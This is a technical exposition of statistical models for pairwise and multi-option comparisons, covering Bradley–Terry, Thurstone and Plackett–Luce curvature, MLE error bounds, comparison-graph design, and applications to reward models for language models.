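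An upset is evidence about the judge as well as the utilities. Careless judges make 62% of upsets when the utility difference is 0.5 and 94% when it is 2, so as the difference grows, the analyst increasingly attributes an upset to carelessness, which weakens its effect on the estimated utilities. Beyond a difference of 2.92, almost every upset comes from a careless judge, and the curvature becomes positive again because those judges' own choice function is log-concave.

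If the analyst knows who made each comparison and how noisy each judge is, they can give each comparison its own σ in the loss, which is then a sum of convex terms. If the noise scales are unknown, the loss is still convex in the utilities w for any fixed scales, but not in the utilities and scales together, because it depends on the product of w and 1/σ.

If the noise difference in each comparison is normal with variance σ², and 1/σ² is distributed across comparisons as the square of a standard normal variable, the pooled noise difference has a Cauchy distribution. Heavy tails can therefore arise even when each judge's noise is normal, if the model ignores differences in noise scale between judges.

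### What estimation loses

The table compares the curvature that the two outcomes contribute at a utility difference of 2. The functions have different scales, so the sign of each curvature is more informative than its size.

| Choice function | Better item wins | Worse item wins | Average (Fisher information) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Laplace noise on each item | 0.092 | 0.063 | 0.088 |
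| Laplace noise on the gap | 0.078 | 0 | 0.073 |
| Cauchy noise on the gap | 0.065 | −0.159 | 0.032 |
| 10% random answers | 0.098 | −0.097 | 0.067 |
| Half the judges σ = 0.5, half σ = 2 | 0.059 | −0.100 | 0.036 |

The proof that bounds the Hessian from below fails if an entry is zero or negative. Vojnovic and Yun's error bound for pairs has the same weakness because it divides by the smallest curvature on the permitted range. Under Dawkins' model that curvature is zero, so the bound is infinite.

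The estimates themselves may still converge to the true utilities. Suppose the analyst uses the correct F, and let t* be the true gap of a pair and t the gap under some other utilities w. The slope of the pair's expected penalty with respect to t is

F′(t) (F(t) − F(t*)) / (F(t)(1 − F(t))).

If F has a positive slope everywhere, this is positive when t is too large and negative when t is too small. For any connected comparison graph, the expected loss therefore falls all along the straight line from w to the true utilities, so the true utilities are its only minimum, whether or not F is log-concave.

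As comparisons accumulate, the actual loss approaches the expected loss across the whole bounded range. Misleading minima become rare, and the MLE is consistent, meaning it converges to the true utilities. The failures therefore matter mainly in small samples when F is correct.

However, this argument depends on having the correct F. If the true probabilities do not fit the model, the expected loss can have several minima, and more data will not remove them. An example is the ten-to-one-to-one record repeated forever, where A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. A log-concave F rules out separate minima, whatever the true probabilities are.

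### For and against log-concave noise

The main practical argument for log-concave noise is that it makes the fitting problem convex. Any minimum that a standard algorithm reaches is the best fit, so analysts don't need to restart the search from many places, and two analysts with the same data get the same answer. Log-concave noise also suits the many tasks in which upsets should quickly become rare as the gap in utility grows. If judges compare a circle with one twice its size, a heavy-tailed model predicts far more mistakes than attentive people make.

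The main argument against it concerns gross errors, such as a slip of the finger or a swapped label. The slope of the penalty measures how strongly one upset pulls the estimates of the two items together:

| Gap by which the winner trails | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry | Laplace on the gap | Cauchy | 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
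| 4 | 4.23 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 8.12 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.006 |

The choice function is log-concave exactly when an upset's pull on the estimate never weakens as the gap grows and the upset becomes less believable. Under Thurstone, the pull grows almost in proportion to the gap, so one wrong entry can outweigh many correct ones. Suppose the true gap is 4 and a clerk records 1% of results the wrong way round. With unlimited data that otherwise follow the fitted model, the Thurstone estimate is 2.33 and the Bradley–Terry estimate is 3.56.

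Random answers distort Bradley–Terry estimates too. If judges toss a coin in 10% of comparisons and the analyst ignores it, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.89, a gap of 2 becomes 1.68 and a gap of 4 becomes 2.65. Two items compared directly keep their order, but large gaps shrink much more than small ones.

Of the two standard models, Bradley–Terry is safer when gross errors are likely, because its pull levels off at 1. An analyst who expects many such errors has reason to model them explicitly, which makes the optimisation harder, or to learn the shape of F from data. A log-concave model loses little when errors are rare and no pair is very lopsided.

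### Luce's choice axiom and the limits of pairs

Pairwise data can at best reveal F, leaving open which item noise produced it. Psychologists took up this question because of Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom, and Luce and Patrick Suppes conjectured in 1965 that it was the only reasonable noise to do so. Yellott resolved the conjecture for independent noise with the same distribution on every item.

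Agreement with the axiom on pairs alone does not require the item noise to be Gumbel. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick showed in 1957 that a model agrees with the axiom on pairs exactly when the noise difference is logistic, but several kinds of item noise have a logistic difference. One is Gumbel noise with its sign reversed, because reversing both draws only reverses the sign of their difference, whose distribution is symmetric. Another comes from an example by the statistician R. G. Laha. It meets every technical requirement, although the formula for its characteristic function fills a page and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it.

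Choices among three options separate these cases. For the three items of the running example, ordinary and reversed Gumbel noise predict the same results for every pair but not for the full set:

| Item chosen from all three | Gumbel noise | Reversed Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.702 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.053 |

Yellott proved that once the axiom must hold for pairs and triples, only Gumbel noise remains. The proof uses the characteristic function c(s), the average of e^(isε), which determines the noise distribution completely. Pairs reveal only c(s)c(−s), the squared size of c(s), and nothing about its phase. Triples reveal the product c(s)c(t)c(−s − t). If two kinds of noise share this product and their characteristic functions are never zero, the ratio h of the two functions, after matching their scales, satisfies

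h(s)h(t) = h(s + t).

The only admissible solutions are h(s) = e^(ibs), so one noise distribution is a shifted copy of the other. Shifting the noise equally for all items does not change choices.

Yellott suspected that choice probabilities for triples would identify the noise distribution in every other model as well. A year later, *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (Yellott, 1978) refuted this by constructing two different densities that give identical choice probabilities for all pairs and triples. Both densities have characteristic functions that are zero over whole intervals.

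Normal noise is the exception, because pairwise comparisons are enough to identify it. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that the sum of two independent variables is normal only if both variables are normal. Thurstone had assumed in 1927 that a good fit to his law would confirm normal noise, but no one could have justified that inference before Cramér's proof.

Dawkins' threshold model shows that models can agree closely on pairwise choices but differ on choices among three options. Yellott reports that it fitted Dawkins' pairwise data about as well as the Thurstone model and Luce's axiom, with nearly identical predictions. For three options, however, the threshold model implies that the worst one wins only if the excitation reaches all three thresholds, so its probability of winning does not depend on where the middle option lies. In the running example, C's probability would be 0.045 wherever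 B stood between A and C. No model with independent, identically distributed item noise makes that prediction.

Yellott also found a more intuitive condition that leads to Gumbel noise. If someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered k identical copies of each, it seems natural that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The largest of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted upwards by the same constant for every drink. With bounded noise, the largest of many draws lies near the upper limit, so the probability of choosing the preferred drink approaches 1 as k grows. The condition is less natural if the noise represents a passing mood about coffee in general, since all the cups would then share the same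 noise.

Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal such shared noise. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues studied normal noise that may be correlated across items, to model people's preferences between language-model answers. They proved that infinitely many combinations of utilities and correlations give the same pairwise probabilities. For instance, if items A, B and C have equal utilities, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations. But if the noise on B and C is almost identical and independent of the noise on A, with the same variance, a judge choosing among all three picks A about half the time, instead of a third as when the noise is independent across all three. They also showed that choices of the best of three determine the utilities and correlations, up to the usual freedom in level and unit and any noise common to all items.

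## From curvature to estimation error

Shah and colleagues used the curvature bound to prove that, for every choice function that meets their assumptions, the expected squared error of the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), summed over all items, is at most of order σ²d/(nλ2(L)). They also proved that on well-connected comparison graphs no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. This constant can be enormous, and later work has tried to reduce it.

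### The proof in three steps

Let w* be the true utilities, ŵ the MLE within the range bound, and Δ = ŵ − w* the error. The first step is that the MLE fits the data at least as well as the truth does, since w* was one of the candidates:

ℓ(ŵ) ≤ ℓ(w*).

The second step uses curvature. Write g for the gradient of ℓ at w*, the vector of first derivatives. Strong log-concavity gives

ℓ(ŵ) ≥ ℓ(w*) + gᵀΔ + (γ/(2σ²)) ΔᵀLΔ,

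and combining the two inequalities leaves

(γ/(2σ²)) ΔᵀLΔ ≤ −gᵀΔ.

The left-hand side grows with the square of the error and the right-hand side only in proportion to it, so a large error requires a large gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

ΔᵀLΔ ≤ (4σ⁴/γ²) gᵀL†g,

where L† is the pseudo-inverse of L, which inverts L on vectors that sum to zero.

The third step shows that the gradient at the truth is small. Each comparison contributes a term proportional to V_i, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to that pair's gap, which averages to zero under the model. In the running example under Bradley–Terry, a comparison of A with B gives V = 0.269 with probability 0.731 and V = −0.731 with probability 0.269. Because the terms are independent and average to zero, they largely cancel. If no V_i exceeds ζ in size, then

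E[gᵀL†g] ≤ ζ²(d − 1)/(nσ²).

The factor d − 1 is the number of independent directions in which the utilities can vary once their sum is fixed. Putting the steps together gives

E[ΔᵀLΔ] ≤ 4 (ζ²/γ²) σ²(d − 1)/n.

The quantity ΔᵀLΔ is the squared error in the Laplacian semi-norm. It is the squared error in the difference between two items' utilities, averaged over the comparisons that judges made. Its bound, of order σ²d/n, does not depend on which pairs the judges compared, as long as the graph is connected. Since ΔᵀLΔ ≥ λ2(L)‖Δ‖², the squared error in the utilities themselves, ‖Δ‖², has a bound of order σ²d/(nλ2(L)).

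Shah and colleagues also show that, for every t ≥ 1, the probability that the squared error exceeds t times a fixed multiple of (ζ²/γ²)σ²d/n is at most e^(−t).

### The constant ζ

Shah and colleagues define

ζ = max F′(t) / [F(2B/σ)(1 − F(2B/σ))],

with the maximum over gaps from 0 to 2B/σ. The numerator is the steepest slope of the choice function, and the denominator is small when the most lopsided permitted pair is nearly certain to go one way. A large ζ therefore means that a single surprising result could pull hard on the estimate.

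With B = σ = 1, ζ is 2.38 for Bradley–Terry and 17.9 for Thurstone. The journal article prints γ = 0.25 and ζ = 1.43 for Bradley–Terry, but its definitions give γ = 0.105 and ζ = 2.38. The paper's first version had ζ/γ in the bound on the expected error and ζ²/γ² in the bound on bad samples. The journal version has ζ²/γ² in both bounds, which agrees with the derivation above.

### Why no estimator can do much better

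The lower bound uses Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can identify one of many candidates from noisy data. Shah and colleagues construct many utility vectors that are far enough apart that confusing two of them is a real error, but close enough that the comparisons barely distinguish them. An estimator with a small error on every vector could identify which one generated the data, and Fano's inequality rules this out.

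The constant ζ also appears in a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily two data distributions can be told apart. If two utility vectors differ by v, the divergence between the data they generate is at most nζvᵀLv/σ². For 20 items, the construction gives about 380 vectors with a divergence of at most 0.2 between any two. Any method of guessing which one produced the data will be wrong at least 85% of the time.

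This gives a minimum error of order σ²d/(ζn) in the Laplacian semi-norm, provided n is large enough for the candidate vectors to fit inside the range bound. The upper and lower bounds therefore depend on d, n and σ in the same way, but differ in their dependence on ζ and γ, which Shah and colleagues treat as constants.

For squared error in the utilities, the lower bound is at least of order d²/n for every graph. The d − 1 nonzero eigenvalues of L sum to 2, so λ2(L) is at most 2/(d − 1). A total error of order d²/n is an error of order d/n per item. The average item appears in 2n/d comparisons, so the error per item is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons per item.

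### Which pairs to compare

Several graphs reach the best possible order, d²/n, including the complete graph, the star and expanders. In the complete graph, judges compare every pair equally often. In the star, they compare every item with one central item. An expander is a sparse graph in which every group of up to half the items has many links to the rest. Shah and colleagues recommend expanders with few links per item for small samples, because comparing every pair even once takes d(d − 1)/2 comparisons.

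On a path, where judges compare each item only with its neighbours in some fixed order, λ2(L) shrinks like 1/d³. The lower bound contains 1/λ2(L) and the upper bound contains d/λ2(L), so the error is between order d³/n and order d⁴/n. The same range holds for a cycle and for a "barbell", two complete graphs joined by a single edge.

When all items have equal utility, one can calculate the large-sample error exactly. Under Bradley–Terry with σ = 1, every comparison then has a curvature of 1/4, and the total squared error is 4 tr(L†)/n, where tr(L†) is the sum of the inverses of the nonzero eigenvalues of L. For 20 items and 10,000 comparisons:

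| Graph | Pairs compared | Comparisons per pair | Root-mean-square error per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 190 | 53 | 0.060 |
| Star | 19 | 526 | 0.083 |
| Cycle | 20 | 500 | 0.115 |
| Barbell | 91 | 110 | 0.118 |
| Path | 19 | 526 | 0.159 |

The path would need seven times as many comparisons to match the complete graph's accuracy. Yet the estimated difference between two neighbours on the path has a standard error of 0.087, exactly the same as for any pair in the complete graph. This is why the error in the Laplacian semi-norm does not depend on the graph. The path is less accurate overall because errors add up along the chain, so the estimated difference between its two end items has a standard error of 0.38.

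The bound for the path is loose because dividing by λ2(L) treats all 19 directions as if each were measured as poorly as the worst one. For 20 items, this overstates tr(L†) by a factor of about 12. For a path, tr(L†) grows like d³/6, so the error for equal items is of order d³/n. Shah and colleagues proved that σ²tr(L†)/n is the right order when judges report each difference as a number with normal noise, and conjectured that the same holds for choices.

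*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) supports this for Bradley–Terry when each pair joined by an edge is compared many times. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama treat the graph as an electrical circuit with a unit resistor on every edge, so the resistance between two items is lower when more and shorter routes connect them. Their estimator converts each pair's wins and losses into log-odds and fits utilities to them by least squares. Its relative error in the strengths scales with the square root of the resistance, and they prove that no method can do much better. The average resistance between two items on a path is about d/3, which again suggests d³/n.

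These rankings of graphs ignore the utilities, which can reverse the order. For three items with utilities 1, 0 and −1, comparing all pairs gives a total squared error of 12.5/n, and comparing only neighbours gives 13.6/n. With utilities of 3, 0 and −3, comparing all pairs gives 82/n and comparing only neighbours 59/n, because the best item beats the worst 99.8% of the time, so a third of the comparisons provide almost no information. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) shows a similar effect for long lists under Bradley–Terry, where an item's rank depends mainly on comparisons with items of similar utility. An analyst who already has a rough order can therefore gain accuracy by concentrating on close pairs, provided the graph stays well connected.

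### Simulations and the Mechanical Turk study

Shah and colleagues checked the rates on data simulated from the Thurstone model, with B = σ = 1 and randomly chosen pairs. For 8, 16, 32 and 64 items, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/n, and the four curves converged when divided by d². They then compared four graphs under six ways of generating the true utilities, some designed to be hard for a particular graph. The complete graph and the star had the lowest errors, and the path and the barbell had the highest. The error on the complete graph and the star remained proportional to d²/n even with the utilities designed to be hardest for them.

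They also tested the graphs on people. For each of three tasks, they recruited 140 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them 20 cents each to compare the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between American cities. They assigned each worker at random to one of five graphs: complete, expander, two-dimensional grid, barbell or path. They then fitted the Thurstone model to the answers of five workers at a time and compared the estimates with the true values.

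The complete graph did best overall and the path worst, as the theory predicts. This is encouraging because real workers may not follow the Thurstone model with a single noise scale. However, the study had only about 28 workers per graph in each task, and Shah and colleagues caution that errors in the model can change which graph is best.

### Choices or scores

The same theory helps decide whether to ask judges for choices or scores. Suppose a score equals the item's utility plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_c. If judges score each item n/d times, the total squared error is σ_c²d²/n, the same order as for choices on a complete graph. (Shah and colleagues print d/n for both methods, but this doesn't affect their conclusion that the two scale alike.) The better method therefore depends on the two noise levels, not on the number of items or answers.

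Shah and colleagues leave the exact threshold open, but for many items of nearly equal utility it can be calculated from the large-sample error. With equal numbers of answers, choices under the Thurstone model give a smaller error than scores when σ is below about 1.13σ_c. If people compared two items by scoring each and subtracting, σ would be 1.41σ_c and scores would give the smaller error. Choices are therefore better only if direct comparison removes a good part of that noise, or if people can make more choices than scores in the same time. With twice as many choices as scores, the threshold rises to about 1.6σ_c.

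The seven-task study described at the start fits this account. Direct comparison removed much of the noise in judging circles but little of it in counting spelling mistakes, where scores gave slightly lower squared error.

Choices nevertheless gave better rankings in all three tasks for which the researchers estimated utilities. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.547 for choices and 0.085 for scores on city distances, 0.513 and 0.304 on piano notes, and 0.277 and 0.129 on spelling. A method can therefore have a lower squared error and still put more pairs of items in the wrong order.

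### How pessimistic the bound is

For 20 equal items on a complete graph, the large-sample error is 4(d − 1)/(nλ2(L)) when σ = 1. The bound from the three-step proof is the same expression multiplied by ζ²/γ², so this ratio measures how much the bound overstates the error:

| Range bound B | γ | ζ | Overstatement, ζ²/γ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 2.38 | 514 |
| 2 | 0.0177 | 14.2 | 640,000 |
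| 5 | 0.000045 | 5,507 | 1.5 × 10^16 |

Under Bradley–Terry, γ shrinks like e^(−2B/σ) and ζ grows like e^(2B/σ), so the ratio grows like e^(8B/σ). The actual error in this example stays at 0.060 per item whatever B the analyst assumes, because the items are equal.

Some exponential growth is unavoidable when pairs are lopsided. If judges compare only two items, the large-sample variance of the estimated gap is 4/n when the true gap is 0, 57/n when it is 4 and 22,000/n when it is 10. But this variance grows like e^(2B/σ), far more slowly than the bound. For randomly chosen graphs, *$\ell_{\infty}$-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) reports that the upper and lower bounds on squared error still differ by a factor of e^(2κ), where κ is the range of the utilities. That factor is about 3,000 when the range is 4. In their setting, Hendrickx and colleagues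 improved the bound on squared relative error from one containing b⁵ to one containing b², where b is the largest ratio between two strengths.

Two changes to the proof remove most of the excess. The first is to bound the gradient using the average of V_i², since only the average matters, where the proof now replaces each V_i² with its largest possible value, ζ². That average is the Fisher information, which is at most 1/4 under Bradley–Terry.

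The second change uses the curvature near the true utilities instead of the worst curvature on the whole range. Under Bradley–Terry, the penalty's second derivative is Λ(1 − Λ) and its third is Λ(1 − Λ)(1 − 2Λ). Since 1 − 2Λ lies between −1 and 1, the third derivative is never larger in absolute value than the second. This property, a form of self-concordance, means that the curvature falls by at most a factor of e when the gap changes by 1.

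Let H* be the Hessian at the true utilities. If every compared pair's estimated gap is within 1 of its true gap, self-concordance gives

ℓ(ŵ) ≥ ℓ(w*) + gᵀΔ + 0.368 ΔᵀH*Δ.

The rest of the proof goes through with H* in place of (γ/σ²)L. Under Bradley–Terry the covariance matrix of the gradient is H*/n, so the average of gᵀH*†g is exactly (d − 1)/n, and the bound becomes

ΔᵀH*Δ ≤ 7.4 gᵀH*†g, typically about 7.4(d − 1)/n.

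Neither γ nor ζ appears. We can use convexity to show that the condition on the gaps holds. If ŵ were too far from w*, the line segment between them would contain a point where the largest change in a gap is exactly 1. That point would fit at least as well as w*, which the inequality rules out when there are enough comparisons.

For the running example with 100 comparisons of each pair, these are the resulting values for the total squared error:

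| Method | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Original bound, with ζ²/γ² | 13.7 |
| Fisher information in place of ζ² | 0.60 |
| Curvature at the true utilities, typical sample | 0.36 |
| Large-sample value | 0.042 |

The original bound is useless here, because the total squared error between two permitted utility vectors for three items can never exceed 8. The local bound still gets worse when compared pairs are truly lopsided, because H* is then small. It also needs more data before it applies. But choosing a cautious B no longer makes the bound worse. Analysts should compute standard errors from the Hessian at the estimate, and use the worst-case bound to see how the error scales with the number of items and comparisons.

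### Bias from the range bound

The range bound can also bias estimates toward zero. Suppose an item's true utility is B. Random error alone would put its estimate sometimes above B and sometimes below, but the bound rules out estimates above B, so the average estimate is too low. Estimates for items near −B are too high on average for the same reason.

In *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) simulated five Bradley–Terry comparisons of each pair among 25 items, with utilities spread evenly from −1 to 1. Over 5,000 repetitions, the MLE with B = 1 systematically underestimated the utilities of the best items and overestimated those of the worst. In a tournament or in school grading, this means the strongest players or students lose points on average.

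They proved that, with k comparisons of every pair, the largest bias of any item can be at least of order 1/√(dk). The random error of a single item is of the same order, so the bias does not become negligible relative to it as data accumulate. They reduce the bias by fitting the model with a bound A larger than the true bound B. For any fixed A above B, the bias falls to order 1/(dk), apart from logarithmic factors, while the total squared error stays at the optimal order of 1/k. Some bound is still needed, because without one an unbeaten item would get an infinite estimate.

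A two-item calculation shows the size of the effect. Let the true gap be 2, the largest that B = 1 allows. With 100 comparisons, the average estimated gap is 1.89 under the bound B = 1 and 2.04 under the stretched bound A = 2. With 10 comparisons, the averages are 1.72 and 2.36, so stretching the bound changes the bias from −0.28 to a slightly larger +0.36. This example shows why the theorem of Wang and colleagues requires d and k to be large enough.

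### When errors change the order

Many users of comparison data care only about which of two items is better. An estimate ranks the two correctly whenever its error in the utility difference is smaller than the true difference. In the example of 20 nearly equal items on a complete graph, the standard error of a difference is 0.087, so two items that truly differ by 0.1 are misordered about 13% of the time, and two that differ by 0.3 only about 0.03% of the time.

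Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this observation into a bound for learned scoring functions, such as the reward models used to train language models. They call the true difference in score the margin. For any threshold k above 0, the share of test pairs that the fitted function orders correctly is at least

P(|margin| ≥ k) − C/(k²λ_conn).

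C falls as the sample grows and rises as the function class becomes more flexible. The connectivity λ_conn measures whether two scoring functions that differ on the test items must also differ on the training pairs. If they need not, the training data cannot determine which function is right. When every item has its own free utility, λ_conn is equivalent to λ2(L).

In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues kept the order of the true scores but spaced them evenly, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible. This improved accuracy, mostly in small samples and for the pairs whose scores had been closest. In a second experiment, they varied which items appeared as the losing option. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, and could be poor even when it was high. Choosing the losing items to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

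They also trained reward models on 10,000 preference pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10^−4) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but beats the two safety-focused datasets. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its higher connectivity to the test pairs. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of matching the test data. PKU-SafeRLHF also does slightly better than HH-RLHF despite lower values on both measures.

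### Error bounds for every item at once

The total error can be small even when the error in one item is large. On the path of 20 equal items, the standard error is 0.11 in the middle and 0.22 at the ends. Ranking therefore requires a bound on the largest error of any item, and the classical large-sample theory of the MLE does not provide one when the number of items grows with the data.

The survey by Fang and colleagues traces how statisticians closed this gap for Bradley–Terry. Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao proved in 1999 that if judges compare every pair, the largest error tends to zero as the number of items grows. In later work, judges compare only a random share p of the pairs. A 2020 proof needed p of order (log d)³/d, and more recent proofs need only (log d)/d, the point at which a random graph becomes connected. For 1,000 items, ignoring constant factors, this lowers the requirement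 from about a third of all pairs to less than 1%.

The newer proofs use a leave-one-out argument, which compares an item's estimate with the estimate from a dataset that omits all of that item's comparisons. The second estimate is independent of the item's wins and losses, so the random error in those results is much easier to analyse.

Other results in the survey show that each item's estimate is approximately normal in large samples, so analysts can compute confidence intervals for the utilities. Chao Gao and colleagues proved this in 2023 for random graphs only slightly denser than the connectivity threshold. Ruijian Han and Yiming Xu extended it in 2025 to fixed graphs and to rankings of several items by treating the Fisher information matrix as a Laplacian in which each pair's weight reflects its curvature. Their result allows some items to have many more comparisons than others, but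 only within limits, because poorly measured items can worsen the estimates of well-measured ones.

Those limits matter because real comparison graphs are uneven. Fang and colleagues compute the second smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian rescaled by the number of comparisons per item. It is 0.665 for a simulated random graph with 1,000 items but only 0.053 for a graph of matches between 1,103 professional tennis players, most of whom never overlapped with players from other decades. They say it is still an open problem to find a single theory of the largest error that covers all such graphs.

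## Choices among several options and utilities computed from features

Judges often pick from more than two options, and analysts often know something about the items, such as the price of a phone or the text of an answer. Shift-invariance and strong log-concavity both extend to these cases, but the curvature is then a matrix instead of a single number.

### The assumptions for m options

A judge sees m options with utilities x = (x_1, …, x_m) and picks one. F(x) is the probability that the judge picks the first option listed. To get another option's probability, Shah and colleagues rotate the list until that option comes first and apply the same F. They also drop the noise scale σ and include the noise in F, because a longer list can make choices noisier.

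They make two assumptions:

- **Shift-invariance:** F(x) depends only on the differences x_i − x_j.
- **Strong log-concavity:** the Hessian of −log F is at least H whenever all utilities lie between −B and B. Here H is a fixed symmetric matrix whose second smallest eigenvalue, λ2(H), is positive.

The smallest eigenvalue cannot be positive, because of shift-invariance. Write **1** for the vector of m ones. Since F(x + c**1**) = F(x) for every c, differentiating log F(x + c**1**) with respect to c at c = 0 gives

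**1**ᵀ ∇log F(x) = 0.

The gradient is therefore orthogonal to **1**. This holds at every x, so one can differentiate again with respect to each utility, which gives

∇²log F(x) **1** = 0.

The Hessian sends **1** to zero, as it did for pairs. The assumption asks for curvature of at least λ2(H) in every direction orthogonal to **1**. One can always take H to be

λ2(H) (I − **11**ᵀ/m),

whose only flat direction is **1**. For two options, λ2(H) is 2γ/σ², so the condition reduces to the pairwise one.

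For longer lists, Prékopa's theorem also implies that F is jointly log-concave in all m utilities if the items' noise terms are independent and have log-concave densities.

### The Plackett–Luce Hessian

In the Plackett–Luce model with noise scale 1, the penalty when the judge picks option 1 is

−log F(x) = log(e^(x_1) + … + e^(x_m)) − x_1.

Let p_i be the probability of picking option i. The first derivative with respect to x_i is p_i, minus 1 if i is the chosen option. Differentiating p_i with respect to x_j gives p_i(1 − p_i) if j = i and −p_i p_j otherwise, so the Hessian is

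diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The chosen option has dropped out, so every outcome contributes the same curvature, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

For any direction v, the curvature is

vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v = Σ p_i v_i² − (Σ p_i v_i)².

This is the variance of v_i when one draws i with probability p_i. It is zero only if all the v_i are equal, since every option has a positive probability. On a bounded range the probabilities cannot approach zero, so λ2 stays above a positive constant and the model satisfies both assumptions.

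The 2015 text by Shah and colleagues has a different factor in front of this matrix. For three options with utility 0, that factor would give λ2 = 1/27, whereas the correct value is 1/3. Their conclusion that λ2 is positive holds with either factor.

For utilities of 1, 0 and −1, the choice probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the Hessian is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.223 | −0.163 | −0.060 |
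| B | −0.163 | 0.185 | −0.022 |
| C | −0.060 | −0.022 | 0.082 |

with eigenvalues 0, 0.119 and 0.371. The flattest direction mainly moves C relative to the other two, because judges seldom pick C. With B = 1, λ2 can fall to 0.089, which happens when two options tie at the top and the third trails by 2.

The off-diagonal entries are −p_i p_j, so a choice of the best option is most informative about pairs in which both options often win. With 300 three-way choices, the estimated difference between A and B has a large-sample variance of 0.019, compared with 0.038 for 300 pairwise comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs. Asking only for the best option is a poor way to rank the weaker options, B and C, because the variance of their estimated difference is 0.051 with three-way choices and 0.038 with pairwise comparisons.

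### How many options to show

The proof for pairs carries over with a new Laplacian. Each choice now contributes the squared differences between all m(m − 1)/2 pairs in the set, and the Hessian of the average loss is at least (λ2(H)/m)L. Shah and colleagues prove that the squared error of the MLE in the Laplacian semi-norm is at most

C · m² G²/λ2(H)² · d/n,

where C is a numerical constant and G is the greatest length of the gradient of log F on the permitted range. When analysts spread the choices evenly over all sets of m items, the squared error in the utilities is of order d²/n, as it is for pairs. No estimator can improve on that order.

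So m affects only the constant, and the theorem does not determine which m is best. For nearly equal utilities under Plackett–Luce, the bound grows like m², so it is about 12 times as large with seven options as with two, but the actual large-sample error is 42% lower. Shah and colleagues say that choosing m needs a more refined model. They treat m as a small fixed number because people struggle to compare many things at once, and cite a recommendation of at most seven.

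Vojnovic and Yun answer part of the question by calculating how the error depends on m for different kinds of item noise. Their constants are exact for items of equal utility. The table gives the squared error for the same number of choices, relative to pairs:

| Options per choice | Gumbel noise (Plackett–Luce) | Laplace noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
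| 5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Under Gumbel noise, the error is always at least half its value for pairs. Under uniform noise, it falls roughly like 1/m², and Vojnovic and Yun prove that no noise with a bounded density gives a faster rate.

The difference comes from how close the best two impressions are, because a small advantage in utility changes the winner only when the two are nearly equal. With uniform noise, the highest draws cluster near the upper limit, so the average distance between the top two shrinks from a third of the noise's width with two options to an eleventh with ten. With Gumbel noise, the average distance is 1.39 with two options and stays above 1 however many options there are.

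Vojnovic and Yun checked this in simulations with ten equal items and 100 choices, repeated 100 times for each set size from 2 to 10. As set size increased, the error levelled off under Gumbel noise but kept falling under uniform noise, as predicted.

The judge's effort weakens the case for large sets. If the time per choice is proportional to the number of options, reaching a given accuracy under Plackett–Luce takes 12.5% more time with sets of three than with pairs, and 33% more with sets of four. These figures also assume that a longer list adds no noise. Larger sets make sense when looking at another option takes little time, for example when the judge sees a page of small pictures.

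### Full rankings and the pairs inside them

A judge who has read four answers can also rank them all. Plackett–Luce treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. When the items have equal utilities, a full ranking gives as much information as about 3.8 pairwise comparisons, while naming only the best gives as much as 1.5.

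Developers of language models have used such rankings to train reward models. For InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, OpenAI had people rank several answers to the same prompt. It then split each ranking into all its pairs and fitted Bradley–Terry to them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares this method with maximizing the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the whole ranking.

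Both methods converge to the true utilities if Plackett–Luce is correct, but the full likelihood has lower variance in large samples. Zhu and colleagues' finite-sample bound is nevertheless larger for the full likelihood, because it includes a factor of m⁴ that is absent for the split rankings. They attribute this to a loose proof. In their simulations with rankings of four and nine options, the full likelihood gave a smaller error, by a wider margin with nine.

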